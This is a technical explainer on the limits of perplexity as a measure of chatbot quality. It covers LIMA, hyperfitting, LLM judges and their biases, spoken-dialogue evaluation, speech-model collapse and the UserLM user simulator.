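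Evaluators should apply both measures to the same replies, because separate averages can hide a failure. Suppose half of one chatbot's replies are polite but irrelevant and the other half are relevant but rude. Half of a second chatbot's replies are both polite and relevant, and the other half are neither. Both chatbots score 50% for politeness and 50% for relevance, but only the second ever gives a good reply. Multiplying the two ratings for each reply before averaging, as Ko's team did, reveals the difference.

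Gao and colleagues tested this kind of multiplied score on the 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. They had trained one set of models to predict which replies would get more upvotes and answers on Reddit, and another model to tell human replies from random or machine-written ones. The reply with the higher predicted popularity was the one judges preferred 62.9% of the time. Multiplying predicted popularity by the score for sounding human raised this to 79.2%.

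## LIMA: perplexity rising while an assistant's answers improved

Steering a chatbot away from the recorded replies can raise its held-out perplexity even when the steering works. In 2023, researchers saw a similar rise while training an assistant to answer questions well.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. They took 400 of these examples from Stack Exchange and 200 from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and wrote 200 themselves. The rest came from Reddit stories and an existing collection of instructions. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. They trained the model for 15 passes through the examples.

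During training, the researchers measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples. They also had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) rate the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Perplexity and the helpfulness scores both rose as training continued. Rising perplexity is normally a sign of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The trend was similar for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and for other mixtures of training data.

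Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts, from those saved between the fifth and tenth passes. A preference rate measured on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it can reveal only large differences. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers found the chosen version's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, 65% of the time. The crowdworkers judged only the final version, so their votes don't show whether people's ratings would have improved during training as ChatGPT's did.

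The scores ChatGPT gave may partly reflect formatting, because its instructions reserved the top mark for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model could therefore gain points by learning an assistant's layout. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two other models on LIMA's examples. GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of models trained on more than 50,000 shorter, trivia-like examples, but the LIMA-trained models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The perplexity result also comes from only one held-out dataset, one judge and one training recipe.

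### Later tests of the same pattern

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) reports a similar result for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples. Held-out loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was lowest after two passes through the data, but the model's answers won the most comparisons after 11. The win rate was corrected for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

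Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a more extreme test in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They trained models on 2,000 short passages until the models predicted those passages almost perfectly. The models then continued other texts, and people compared each continuation with the original. The table shows how often people judged a 224-token continuation to be at least as good as the original.

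| Model | Perplexity before → after | Greedy search, before | Sampling, before | Greedy search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 245 → 467 | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 → 545 | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 → 389 | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 → 255 | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% |

Perplexity rose sharply for every model, and so did the ratings. Much of the gain in ratings came from reducing the repetition that greedy search produces. The 8-billion-parameter Llama improved by only 4.4 points over sampling from the original model, and not at all on shorter continuations. The texts were stories, news and encyclopedia articles, so the test supports LIMA's pattern for open-ended text but not specifically for conversation.

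### How confidence raises perplexity

Suppose a held-out answer has 100 tokens. Early in training, the model gives 90 of them a probability of 0.5 each. The other ten are places where the writer used wording that the model doesn't favor, and they get 0.1 each. With further training, the model becomes more confident in its own way of answering. The 90 tokens rise to 0.8, and the other ten fall to 0.0001. The average negative log-probability changes as follows:

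$$\begin{aligned}\text{before:}\quad & 0.9\ln\frac{1}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{1}{0.1}=0.62+0.23=0.85\\ \text{after:}\quad & 0.9\ln\frac{1}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{1}{0.0001}=0.20+0.92=1.12\end{aligned}$$

Perplexity rises from 2.3 to 3.1, although the model now predicts 90% of the tokens better. The ten improbable tokens account for 82% of the total loss, up from 27%. A user might notice nothing wrong, because the model writes its answers in wording to which it assigns high probability.

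Carlsson and colleagues found this kind of change in their models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average probability of the top token rose from 48% to 74%, while perplexity on the original texts rose from 13 to 103.

Greater confidence explains the higher perplexity but not the better output from greedy search, which picks the top-ranked token whether its probability is 48% or 74%. The training must also have changed which token ranked first. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) finds that a model trained this way ranked a different token first in about 38% of steps.

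### A proof about perplexity and correctness

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied confidence mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Their theorem is about copying a string of 0s and 1s. It applies to Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, if they predict each token from the ones before it and always output the most probable next token. Their method of marking token positions must also meet a technical condition, which most common methods do.

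Suppose such a model can correctly copy every prefix of some infinite string, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then, by the theorem, for every sufficiently large length there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is below −ln(1 − γ) plus any small margin chosen in advance. If the model is completely certain about the string it copies correctly, its perplexity on the miscopied strings approaches 1, the best possible value.

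The proof changes one bit of the string that the model can copy. In a long enough input, one bit has so little influence that the model still outputs the original string. The output is wrong only at that bit, and averaging over the whole string hides the error. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the changed bit a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.999. The model's perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 on the string it copies correctly.

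The researchers also analyzed a simpler case, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*, its confidence. If its accuracy is *a*, its log-perplexity is

$$L=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Now suppose a second model has a higher confidence *c′*. Setting the two log-perplexities equal gives the accuracy *a′* that it needs to match the first model's perplexity:

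$$a'=\frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

Plotting *a′* against confidence gives an iso-perplexity curve, along which perplexity is constant. Compared with a model that has 80% accuracy and 80% confidence, a model with 95% confidence has lower perplexity only if its accuracy is above 84.7%. At 99% confidence, its accuracy must be above 89.3%. A developer choosing by perplexity would therefore pick the first model over one with 84% accuracy and 95% confidence, even though the second makes fewer mistakes.

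The opposite error occurs when the first model is too cautious. If it has 90% accuracy but only 60% confidence, a second model with 80% confidence has lower perplexity if its accuracy is above 76.3%. The developer could then pick a model that makes more than twice as many mistakes.

In this simplified case, a developer could avoid both errors by first setting each model's confidence equal to its accuracy, which minimizes its perplexity. Above 50% accuracy, the more accurate model would then always have the lower perplexity. The equivalent for a language model would be tuning its temperature on separate held-out text before computing perplexity. This would correct the model's overall confidence but would not bring its preferred wording closer to other people's.

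Veličković and colleagues then trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd or even number of 1s, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity was a good sign of higher accuracy. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

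The theorem proves that certain failures exist in a task with one right answer, not that choosing a chatbot by perplexity usually gives the wrong one. Conversation has no single string to copy, but the averaging problem still applies, since a long answer to a medical question can have low perplexity even if the model has missed a crucial "not".

The iso-perplexity analysis is closer to what happened with LIMA. If we apply it to recorded answers, "accuracy" means how often the model's top token matches the one the person wrote. An assistant can become more confident and more helpful without matching a particular Stack Exchange user more often, so no gain in accuracy offsets the increase in perplexity from its confidence. This may also help explain why perplexity worked for Meena, whose training set was very large and resembled the test conversations. Lower perplexity there probably reflected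 better prediction in general.

### Human votes and language models as judges

Assistant developers now rely heavily on having people vote between two answers, as on Chatbot Arena. Voters judge the text that users receive, including the effects of decoding, and don't need a reference reply. Votes can also compare models with different tokenizers. But collecting them is slow and expensive, and voters disagree. In the LIMA study, pairs of crowdworkers had an agreement score of 82%, which counted half a point when only one called a tie.

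Developers therefore often give the same task to another language model. This judge model reads the prompt and either picks the better of two answers or scores one answer at a time. Metrics such as BLEU can also agree fairly well with votes on assistants' answers when the references are good, but a judge model doesn't need references.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on 2,391 comparisons of assistants' answers. When people had a preference, the judges agreed with it 79% to 85% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of

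$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.78$$

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa seems to include. If so, the judges were good at finding a clear winner but poor at recognizing when two answers were equally good. That is a serious weakness in open-ended conversation, where a prompt often has several good answers.

Agreement was lower in tests with more open-ended material. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time". GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's preferences at only 0.17 to 0.24, depending on its instructions. Scores derived from the answers' perplexity under 56 language models had higher correlations, of 0.31 to 0.46. These scores use the perplexity of generated text, so they are not direct evidence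 about LIMA's result. The comparison may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because a judge that scores answers separately can give both the same mark. For both methods, correlations were lower on pairs that people considered similar in quality.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 between Claude Opus 4.5's and people's ratings of intentionality and style in everyday conversation. With only 50 samples, the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a more favorable result. A judge model and one of the researchers agreed on 74 of 80 comparisons of answers in longer conversations.

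Judging whole conversations is harder still. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who afterwards rated how well they thought the conversation went. The best of four fairly small judge models reached a correlation of 0.32 with these ratings. The most accurate method told the most successful conversations from the least successful 94% of the time, but even picking the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more typical pairs, whose ratings differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, these figures fell to 66% and 61%.

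Two of these judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. This position bias varies greatly between models. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, while Qwen 3 8B favored one position 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still biased. Developers can detect this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) that swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of five judge models from 2026.

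Results on length are inconsistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts for any judge. This is surprising because people often prefer longer answers, so even an unbiased judge might show some correlation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer had extra text. On its scale, where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Switching judges could therefore change the winner for reasons unrelated to answer quality.

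Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper judges that return a probability for each answer instead of writing an explanation. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the accuracy of a typical judge in this group from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judge models from 2026 were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds. A judge could therefore mark an assistant down for the warm tone its developers intended.

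Averaging over many conversations makes judge models more useful, as long as their errors don't consistently favor one system. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a judge rated 360 conversations between simulated users and coding assistants. On single conversations, its agreement with people was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, using a kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. When it compared whole systems, it chose the same winner as people in 100% of pairs for naturalness and 84% for coherence. The test included only pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, so it doesn't show how well the judge would separate systems of nearly equal quality.

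## Spoken dialogue systems: scoring generated replies by their perplexity under another model

Generated-text perplexity measures how well another language model predicts a chatbot's replies. Like judge models, it needs no reference reply, but it is older and takes less compute.

Researchers often evaluate spoken dialogue by generated-text perplexity, using a speech recognizer to transcribe the replies and a separate language model to score the transcripts. This method can be applied even to systems that generate sound directly, which assign no probabilities to words and so have no perplexity comparable with a text chatbot's. The score also seems to measure fluency, because garbled sentences tend to contain words that are hard to predict.

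The calculation is the same as for held-out perplexity, but it uses the tokens of the generated reply and the scoring model's probabilities. *Toward Joint Language Modeling for Speech Units and Text* (2023) pools the average over all replies and gives the scoring model the true transcript of the prompt as context.

The perplexity of generated replies depends heavily on the scoring model. *ESPnet-SDS* (2025), which presents a toolkit for spoken dialogue systems, reports that replies from a small Llama model have a perplexity of 48.2 by its main measure and 165.9 under DialoGPT. The same change can also raise one measure and lower the other. When the researchers replaced the true transcript of the conversation with an automatic one, the perplexity of replies from another small model, SmolLM, rose from 113.7 to 285.1 by the main measure but fell from 301.1 to 286.8 under DialoGPT.

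### Scoring a reply with and without its context

Some evaluators score the reply without its context, so the score doesn't reflect whether the reply is relevant. Suppose two chatbots answer "Where do you go to relax?" with "i love the beach in summer" and "i missed the bus this morning". A scoring model might give each six-word reply a log-probability of −24 on its own, which is a perplexity of e⁴, or about 55. With the question as context, the log-probability might rise to −15 for the first reply and fall to −27 for the irrelevant second one, giving perplexities of about 12 and 90.

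In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) trained several models directly on recordings of telephone calls, without text, and compared them with a cascaded system that transcribes speech, generates a text reply and reads it aloud. They cut transcripts of the conversations to 50 words and measured their perplexity under DialoGPT. People also rated how meaningful the conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

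Perplexity also depends on the sampling temperature, because lower temperatures make output more predictable and more repetitive. The researchers therefore generated speech at many temperatures and estimated each system's perplexity at the point where its output was as repetitive as real conversation. The scores in the table take the prompt into account.

| Source of the conversation | Perplexity at the default temperature | Perplexity at human-level repetition | Meaningfulness, rated by people |
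|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded system | 45.9 | 117.1 | 2.70 |
| Best-rated model trained on sound | 605.8 | 365.1 | 2.48 |
| Worst-rated model trained on sound | 195.9 | not available | 1.70 |
| Real conversation | 65.0 | 65.0 | 4.21 |

At the default temperature, the cascaded system had a lower perplexity than real conversation, although people found its speech far less meaningful. Matching the amount of repetition gave real conversation the lower perplexity, but only when the systems generated speech from a prompt. Without a prompt, the cascaded system still had the lower perplexity at matched repetition, with 80.8 against 100.9 for real conversation.

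Perplexity did poorly at ranking the models trained on sound. The model that people rated lowest had the lowest perplexity of the six. The ratings' margins of error, about 0.45, are too wide to rank the models reliably, but the ratings don't suggest that lower perplexity meant more meaningful speech.

*GSLM2* (2026) makes both adjustments. It first sets each speech model's temperature so that repetition is close to the level in real speech. It then transcribes only the generated continuation and scores it with the true prompt as context.

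### Why people don't write the most probable text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* why lower perplexity isn't always better. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens using different decoding methods, then computed the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 itself. One method was nucleus sampling, which they invented and which samples each token only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%.

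| Text | Perplexity | Share that ended in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

HUSE measures how hard it is to tell generated text from human text using each text's probability under the model and people's judgements of how typical it looks. Higher scores are better. Nucleus sampling scored highest, but because HUSE also uses probability, this is only partly independent evidence that nucleus sampling produces text with human-like perplexity.

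Beam search and greedy search had by far the lowest perplexities, and their output often got stuck repeating a phrase. Meena's beam-search replies about the ocean had a similar fault. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it occurs, so a loop becomes easier to predict as it continues, and the perplexity score improves even as the text gets worse. Suppose each token of a phrase has a probability of 0.1 the first time, 0.5 the second, 0.9 the third and 0.99 from then on. The perplexity of the whole text is 10 after one occurrence, 4.5 after two, 2.8 after three and 1.4 after ten.

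Human writing rarely stays highly predictable for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a basic property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious. A speaker who used only expected words would tell listeners very little.

They therefore argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, rather than as low as possible. A much lower perplexity can be a sign of repetition, and a much higher one can be a sign of incoherence. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also compares human text with text generated by simulated users under one model.

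But a chatbot's output can match the perplexity of human text and still be bad. Suppose half of the output consists of loops with a perplexity of 1.5 and the other half is nonsense with a perplexity of 102. The pooled perplexity is √(1.5 × 102), or 12.4, the same as for the human writing in the table. Comparing the spread of scores for individual replies would reveal the problem. Even that may miss subtler faults, since Holtzman and colleagues found that ordinary sampling could also reach the human value at some settings, but the text was then less coherent.

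### Speech models that collapse into gibberish

Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they can overlap with the other speaker or say "uh-huh". In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on recordings of human speech up to an hour long, and in live conversation with a language model that had a synthetic voice. Every model eventually broke down or ran out of room for the conversation history.

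The models broke down by repeating themselves, falling silent for long periods or producing gibberish. In one conversation, a model introduced itself normally. After six minutes it was repeating "you go back to your normal life", after nine it fell silent, and after 13 it said "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven". With recorded speech as input, two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, produced gibberish in all 40 of their conversations, on average after about 13 minutes.

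To detect gibberish, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each minute in which a model spoke at least three words. They checked the labels against the judgments of eight listeners on 40 clips. Gemini's labels matched the majority judgment on 36 clips, and in the other four it missed gibberish that most listeners heard.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether perplexity could separate gibberish from readable speech. They scored 2,750 one-minute segments with GPT-2-large, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Under all three models, the perplexity ranges of gibberish and readable speech overlapped, so no cutoff could separate them. Some gibberish even had much lower perplexity than readable speech. The table shows excerpts from four segments, with scores for each whole segment. The last column gives predictive entropy, the measure they used instead.

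| Excerpt | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Llama | Perplexity, Mistral | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I caught up on some reading. That sounds like a good book." | 36.8 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 0.11 |
| "Hello. My name's Angela. I'm in Ohio. Are you near Orlando?" | 86.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 0.16 |
| "a a– at the Under a a a again a behind" | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.54 |
| "of many of of of of a of four of of all" | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.42 |

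The gibberish scores well because it repeats a few short words. After "of of of", another "of" is easy to predict. The readable speech introduces names and places that the scoring model cannot predict. Adding the other speaker's words as context would probably not solve this, because the repeated words would still be predictable from the dialogue model's earlier output.

The researchers chose these examples to make their point, so the scores are not typical of all segments. Part of the overlap may also come from their definition of gibberish, which excludes repetition that is still understandable. The readable group can therefore contain loops such as "you go back to your normal life", which also tend to have low perplexity.

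### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the speech model itself is about its next text token. The measure suits Moshi and PersonaPlex because they generate text tokens alongside the sound. If the model gives token *i* a probability of *p_t(i)* at moment *t*, its entropy is

$$H_t=-\sum_i p_t(i)\ln p_t(i)$$

A model with entropy H is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^H equally likely tokens, so an entropy of 0.11 corresponds to 1.1 tokens and 6.54 to nearly 700. Readable speech may score so low partly because these models also output padding tokens while listening or pausing, and those are probably easy to predict.

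Across the 2,750 segments, readable ones had an entropy near zero and most gibberish was far above it, so the two groups barely overlapped. Kim and colleagues show this in a scatter plot, from which a developer can't tell how many segments a given cutoff would misclassify. In their experiments on the causes of collapse, they counted an entropy above 2 as gibberish.

Those experiments provide further evidence that entropy tracks the breakdown. When the researchers played the same 90 seconds of audio to the models, average entropy was 0.28 after a fresh start and 7.76 after a long conversation. They traced the gibberish to the loss of the first entry in the models' memory of the conversation. When they kept this entry, entropy stayed low, and a separate test using Gemini's labels found no gibberish in 40 conversations with Moshi.

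The decoding settings probably explain why a highly uncertain model repeats "of" over and over. Both models sampled each text token from only the 25 most probable ones, while Kim and colleagues computed entropy before this restriction. If a model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, the top 25 may be mostly common words such as "of" and "a". The transcript then has low perplexity under another language model, even though the speech model's next-token distribution was nearly flat.

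Predictive entropy requires access to the model's probabilities, which not all five models provided, so the main results rely on Gemini's labels. It also probably misses ordinary loops, because a model stuck on a phrase can give the next word a very high probability. Kim and colleagues measured repetition separately, as the share of four-word sequences in a 32-word stretch that duplicate others. They counted a conversation as repetitive if this share reached 30% in two stretches in a row.

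### The same problem in steered language models

Researchers who steer a language model often use perplexity to check its fluency, as in the study that used it to choose a steering strength for empathy. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They steered eight models towards 60 concepts, such as carrots, with methods that included prompts, fine-tuning and changes to internal activations. The models then responded to general instructions such as "Tell a story". A judge model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and the researchers computed perplexity with a different model, OLMo2-13B.

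Macocco and colleagues list five outputs to show how perplexity behaves. A text that kept repeating that carrots are carrots had the lowest perplexity, 4.29. A simple, well-formed passage about carrots as a source of vitamin A scored slightly higher, at 5.15. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?", which is odd but grammatical, had the highest perplexity, 50.31. They point out that "carrot" is unexpected there and that a short sentence provides little context for predicting its words.

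Across 48 combinations of model and method, including unsteered models, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was 0, though with a sample this size the true correlation could still be about 0.3 in either direction. The researchers suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models, but not for judging individual texts. However, each average covered at least 1,000 texts, so perplexity did not correlate with fluency here even when averaged over many texts.

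The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Two copies of that sentence contain 20 words but only six different ones, a ratio of 0.30. The question about the carrot's sound has a ratio of 0.86.

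The ratio worked well because the steered models mostly failed by repeating themselves, but it would work less well on other failures. The gibberish about the "core offensive" has eight different words out of 12, a ratio of 0.67, which is far above that of the carrot loop. Macocco and colleagues also doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect the subtler effects of better steering methods on fluency.

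### Using perplexity to catch broken text

The perplexity of generated text can still help catch incoherent output, particularly when the text is too random rather than too repetitive. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) tried to make a chatbot's replies more varied by having it choose keywords at a high temperature and then write the reply at a lower one. High temperatures can make text incoherent, which raises its perplexity. The paper used perplexity as an additional measure of quality. To avoid bias, it computed perplexity with a different model from the one it had trained.

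They paired perplexity with Self-BLEU, a diversity score that is the average BLEU of each reply, using the other replies to the same prompt as references. A chatbot that gives the same safe answer every time may have low perplexity, but its Self-BLEU will be 1, the worst possible score. Both scores can still look good if each reply keeps repeating a different phrase, so an evaluator also needs to measure repetition within replies.

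The researchers had also tried GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. When one or both replies barely resembled natural language, neither judge reliably picked the better reply, even when it was clearly more coherent. Perplexity may be more useful than a judge model for such text, although the study did not check either against human ratings.

Comparisons are most informative when the texts differ only in the quality the developer wants to test. Replies need to be the same length because short ones give the scoring model less context. *Generative Spoken Language Model based on continuous word-sized audio tokens* (2023) scored batches of 100 transcripts of exactly 30 words each, partly because perplexity varied so much between samples. Style also affects the score. One fine-tuned model in the steering study generated the phrase "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", and Macocco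 and colleagues found that such original writing raised perplexity without being any less fluent.

To compare a new version of a speech system with the old one, a developer could therefore give both the same prompts, use the same speech recognizer and scoring model, and cut all transcripts to the same length. The perplexity of human replies to those prompts would give the normal range. Replies with perplexity far above that range may be incoherent, and replies far below it may repeat the same words over and over, so the developer should listen to samples of both.

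## User simulators: perplexity where the aim is to predict what people say

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. A good simulator writes as users do, with vague requests and typos, so predicting what people say is close to its goal. Assistants often have a different goal, and LIMA's answers improved while its perplexity rose.

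Developers usually make a simulator by telling an assistant model to play a user. The simulated user tends to be too cooperative, making tidy, complete requests that are easier for the assistant to handle than those of real people.

### How UserLM learned to write like a user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained models to take the user's role by predicting the user's turns in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

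They first removed near-duplicates, including a prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. They then split the data by user, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. This left 343,951 conversations for training and 17,943 for testing.

GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted in each conversation without giving details, such as recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The user simulator learned to predict the next user turn from this summary and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last turn, it learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with three user turns therefore gave four training examples.

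The researchers trained versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, starting from Meta's Llama models. They computed perplexity on the WildChat test users and on 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a separate dataset. USP-8b in the table is an earlier simulator that other researchers fine-tuned on user turns.

| Model | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, with intent | WildChat, no intent | PRISM, no intent |
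|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 | 5.60 | 14.92 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 | 8.30 | 18.58 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 16.08 | 20.80 | 26.08 | 35.02 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 21.40 | 36.29 | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| USP-8b | 21.78 | 30.16 | 32.08 | 50.91 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 48.13 | 40.86 | 98.29 | 89.98 |

Given the user's intent, UserLM-8b had about a fifth of Llama3-8b-Instruct's perplexity on both datasets. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens users wrote was about 4.9 times as high. The PRISM result matters more, because a model could do well on WildChat partly by learning habits particular to that website's users.

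These perplexities are comparable because all the models are from the Llama 3 family and use the same tokenizer. No perplexity is reported for GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a simulator in their other tests. Calculating it requires the probability the model assigns to every token the person wrote, which can't be worked out from the model's replies alone. Even with those probabilities, comparing GPT-4o with the Llama models would require a measure such as bits per byte, because GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer.

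The perplexities with intent are lower than a simulator could reach by guessing what a stranger wants, because GPT-4o wrote the intent summaries after reading the turns that the models had to predict. All the models received the same summaries, so the comparison between them is still fair. Nobody knows how close 4.33 is to the lowest perplexity possible, given how much human replies vary.

### What the six other tests added

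Naous and colleagues did not rely on perplexity alone. They added six tests of how a simulator behaves:

- Variety measures how few words pairs of opening turns have in common.
- Copying measures how many of the simulator's words come from the intent summary. Real users rarely use the summary's wording.
- Ending compares the points where the simulator ends a conversation with those where the real user did. The score, F1, falls if it stops at the wrong time or fails to stop.
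- Naturalness is the average confidence of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, that a person wrote the opening turn.
- For role-keeping, the user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks for the answer. The simulator fails if it starts answering its own question.
- For intent-keeping, the assistant suggests a different topic. The simulator passes if it sticks to its original question.

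| Measure | Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | GPT-4o | USP-8b | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on PRISM, with intent | 20.80 | none | 30.16 | 7.42 | – |
| Variety | 81.4 | 74.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Copying (lower is better) | 15.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending | 3.5 | 1.4 | 21.3 | 63.5 | – |
| Naturalness | 0.1 | 3.3 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Role-keeping | 77.6 | 38.9 | 98.1 | 94.0 | – |
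| Intent-keeping | 55.0 | 71.0 | 97.6 | 94.7 | – |

UserLM-8b had the lowest perplexity and did best on four of the six tests. USP-8b beat it on the other two, role-keeping and intent-keeping, although its perplexity was four times as high. USP-8b also did better than Llama3.2-1b-Instruct on all six tests, despite having much higher perplexity. A developer who used perplexity to choose between these last two would have picked the Llama model, whose text Pangram almost never classified as human-written.

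The ending test illustrates how an important fault can have little effect on perplexity. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens of user text and one end marker. One simulator gives the marker a probability of 0.5 where the user stopped, and a second gives it 0.001 and so will almost never stop. If they predict everything else equally well, the second simulator's perplexity is only 6% higher (500^(1/101) ≈ 1.06), because the marker is one token in 101.

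### A harder test for GPT-4o

The researchers then tested whether a more realistic user changes an assistant's results. GPT-4o, as the assistant, attempted 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation, ten times with each simulator. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace much more, and in 44% of conversations it added demands of its own, such as a name for the function. But it also left out information. Every piece of information in the mathematics tasks was necessary, and the two simulators differed greatly in how much of it they passed on:

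| Tasks | Information given by GPT-4o as user | Information given by UserLM-8b | Success with GPT-4o as user | Success with UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.1% | 76.5% | 85% | 46% |
| Programming | 79.1% | 76.6% | 70% | 63% |

Success fell by 39 points on mathematics, where UserLM-8b gave much less information, and by 7 on programming, where the amount of information was similar. Real users also forget details, but an assistant cannot be blamed for failing a problem if it never received a number it needed. Without results from people on the same tasks, we cannot tell how much of the drop was realistic.

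UserLM-8b also needed restrictions and filtering to produce usable conversations. The researchers stopped it from starting a turn with "I", "You" or "Here", ending the conversation, or writing more than 25 words. They discarded turns that repeated an earlier one or the task description word for word. These rules give many real user turns a probability of zero, so the restricted model would have infinite perplexity, even though the unrestricted model had the lowest perplexity in the study.

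In a later study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out customer service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The study's index combines conversational behavior, the agent's success rate and ratings of the agent, with 100 as the best score. People scored 92.7 when one group was compared with another. The best simulator scored 76.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and UserLM-8b 62.0.

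The agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the user differed from its success rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for UserLM-8b. Each figure is uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so GPT-4o's advantage is slight, but the results don't support the idea that UserLM-8b gives more accurate success rates on such tasks. The tasks also came with detailed instructions, whereas UserLM-8b had learned from brief summaries. Low perplexity on chats with ChatGPT was therefore a poor guide to realism in a different kind of conversation.

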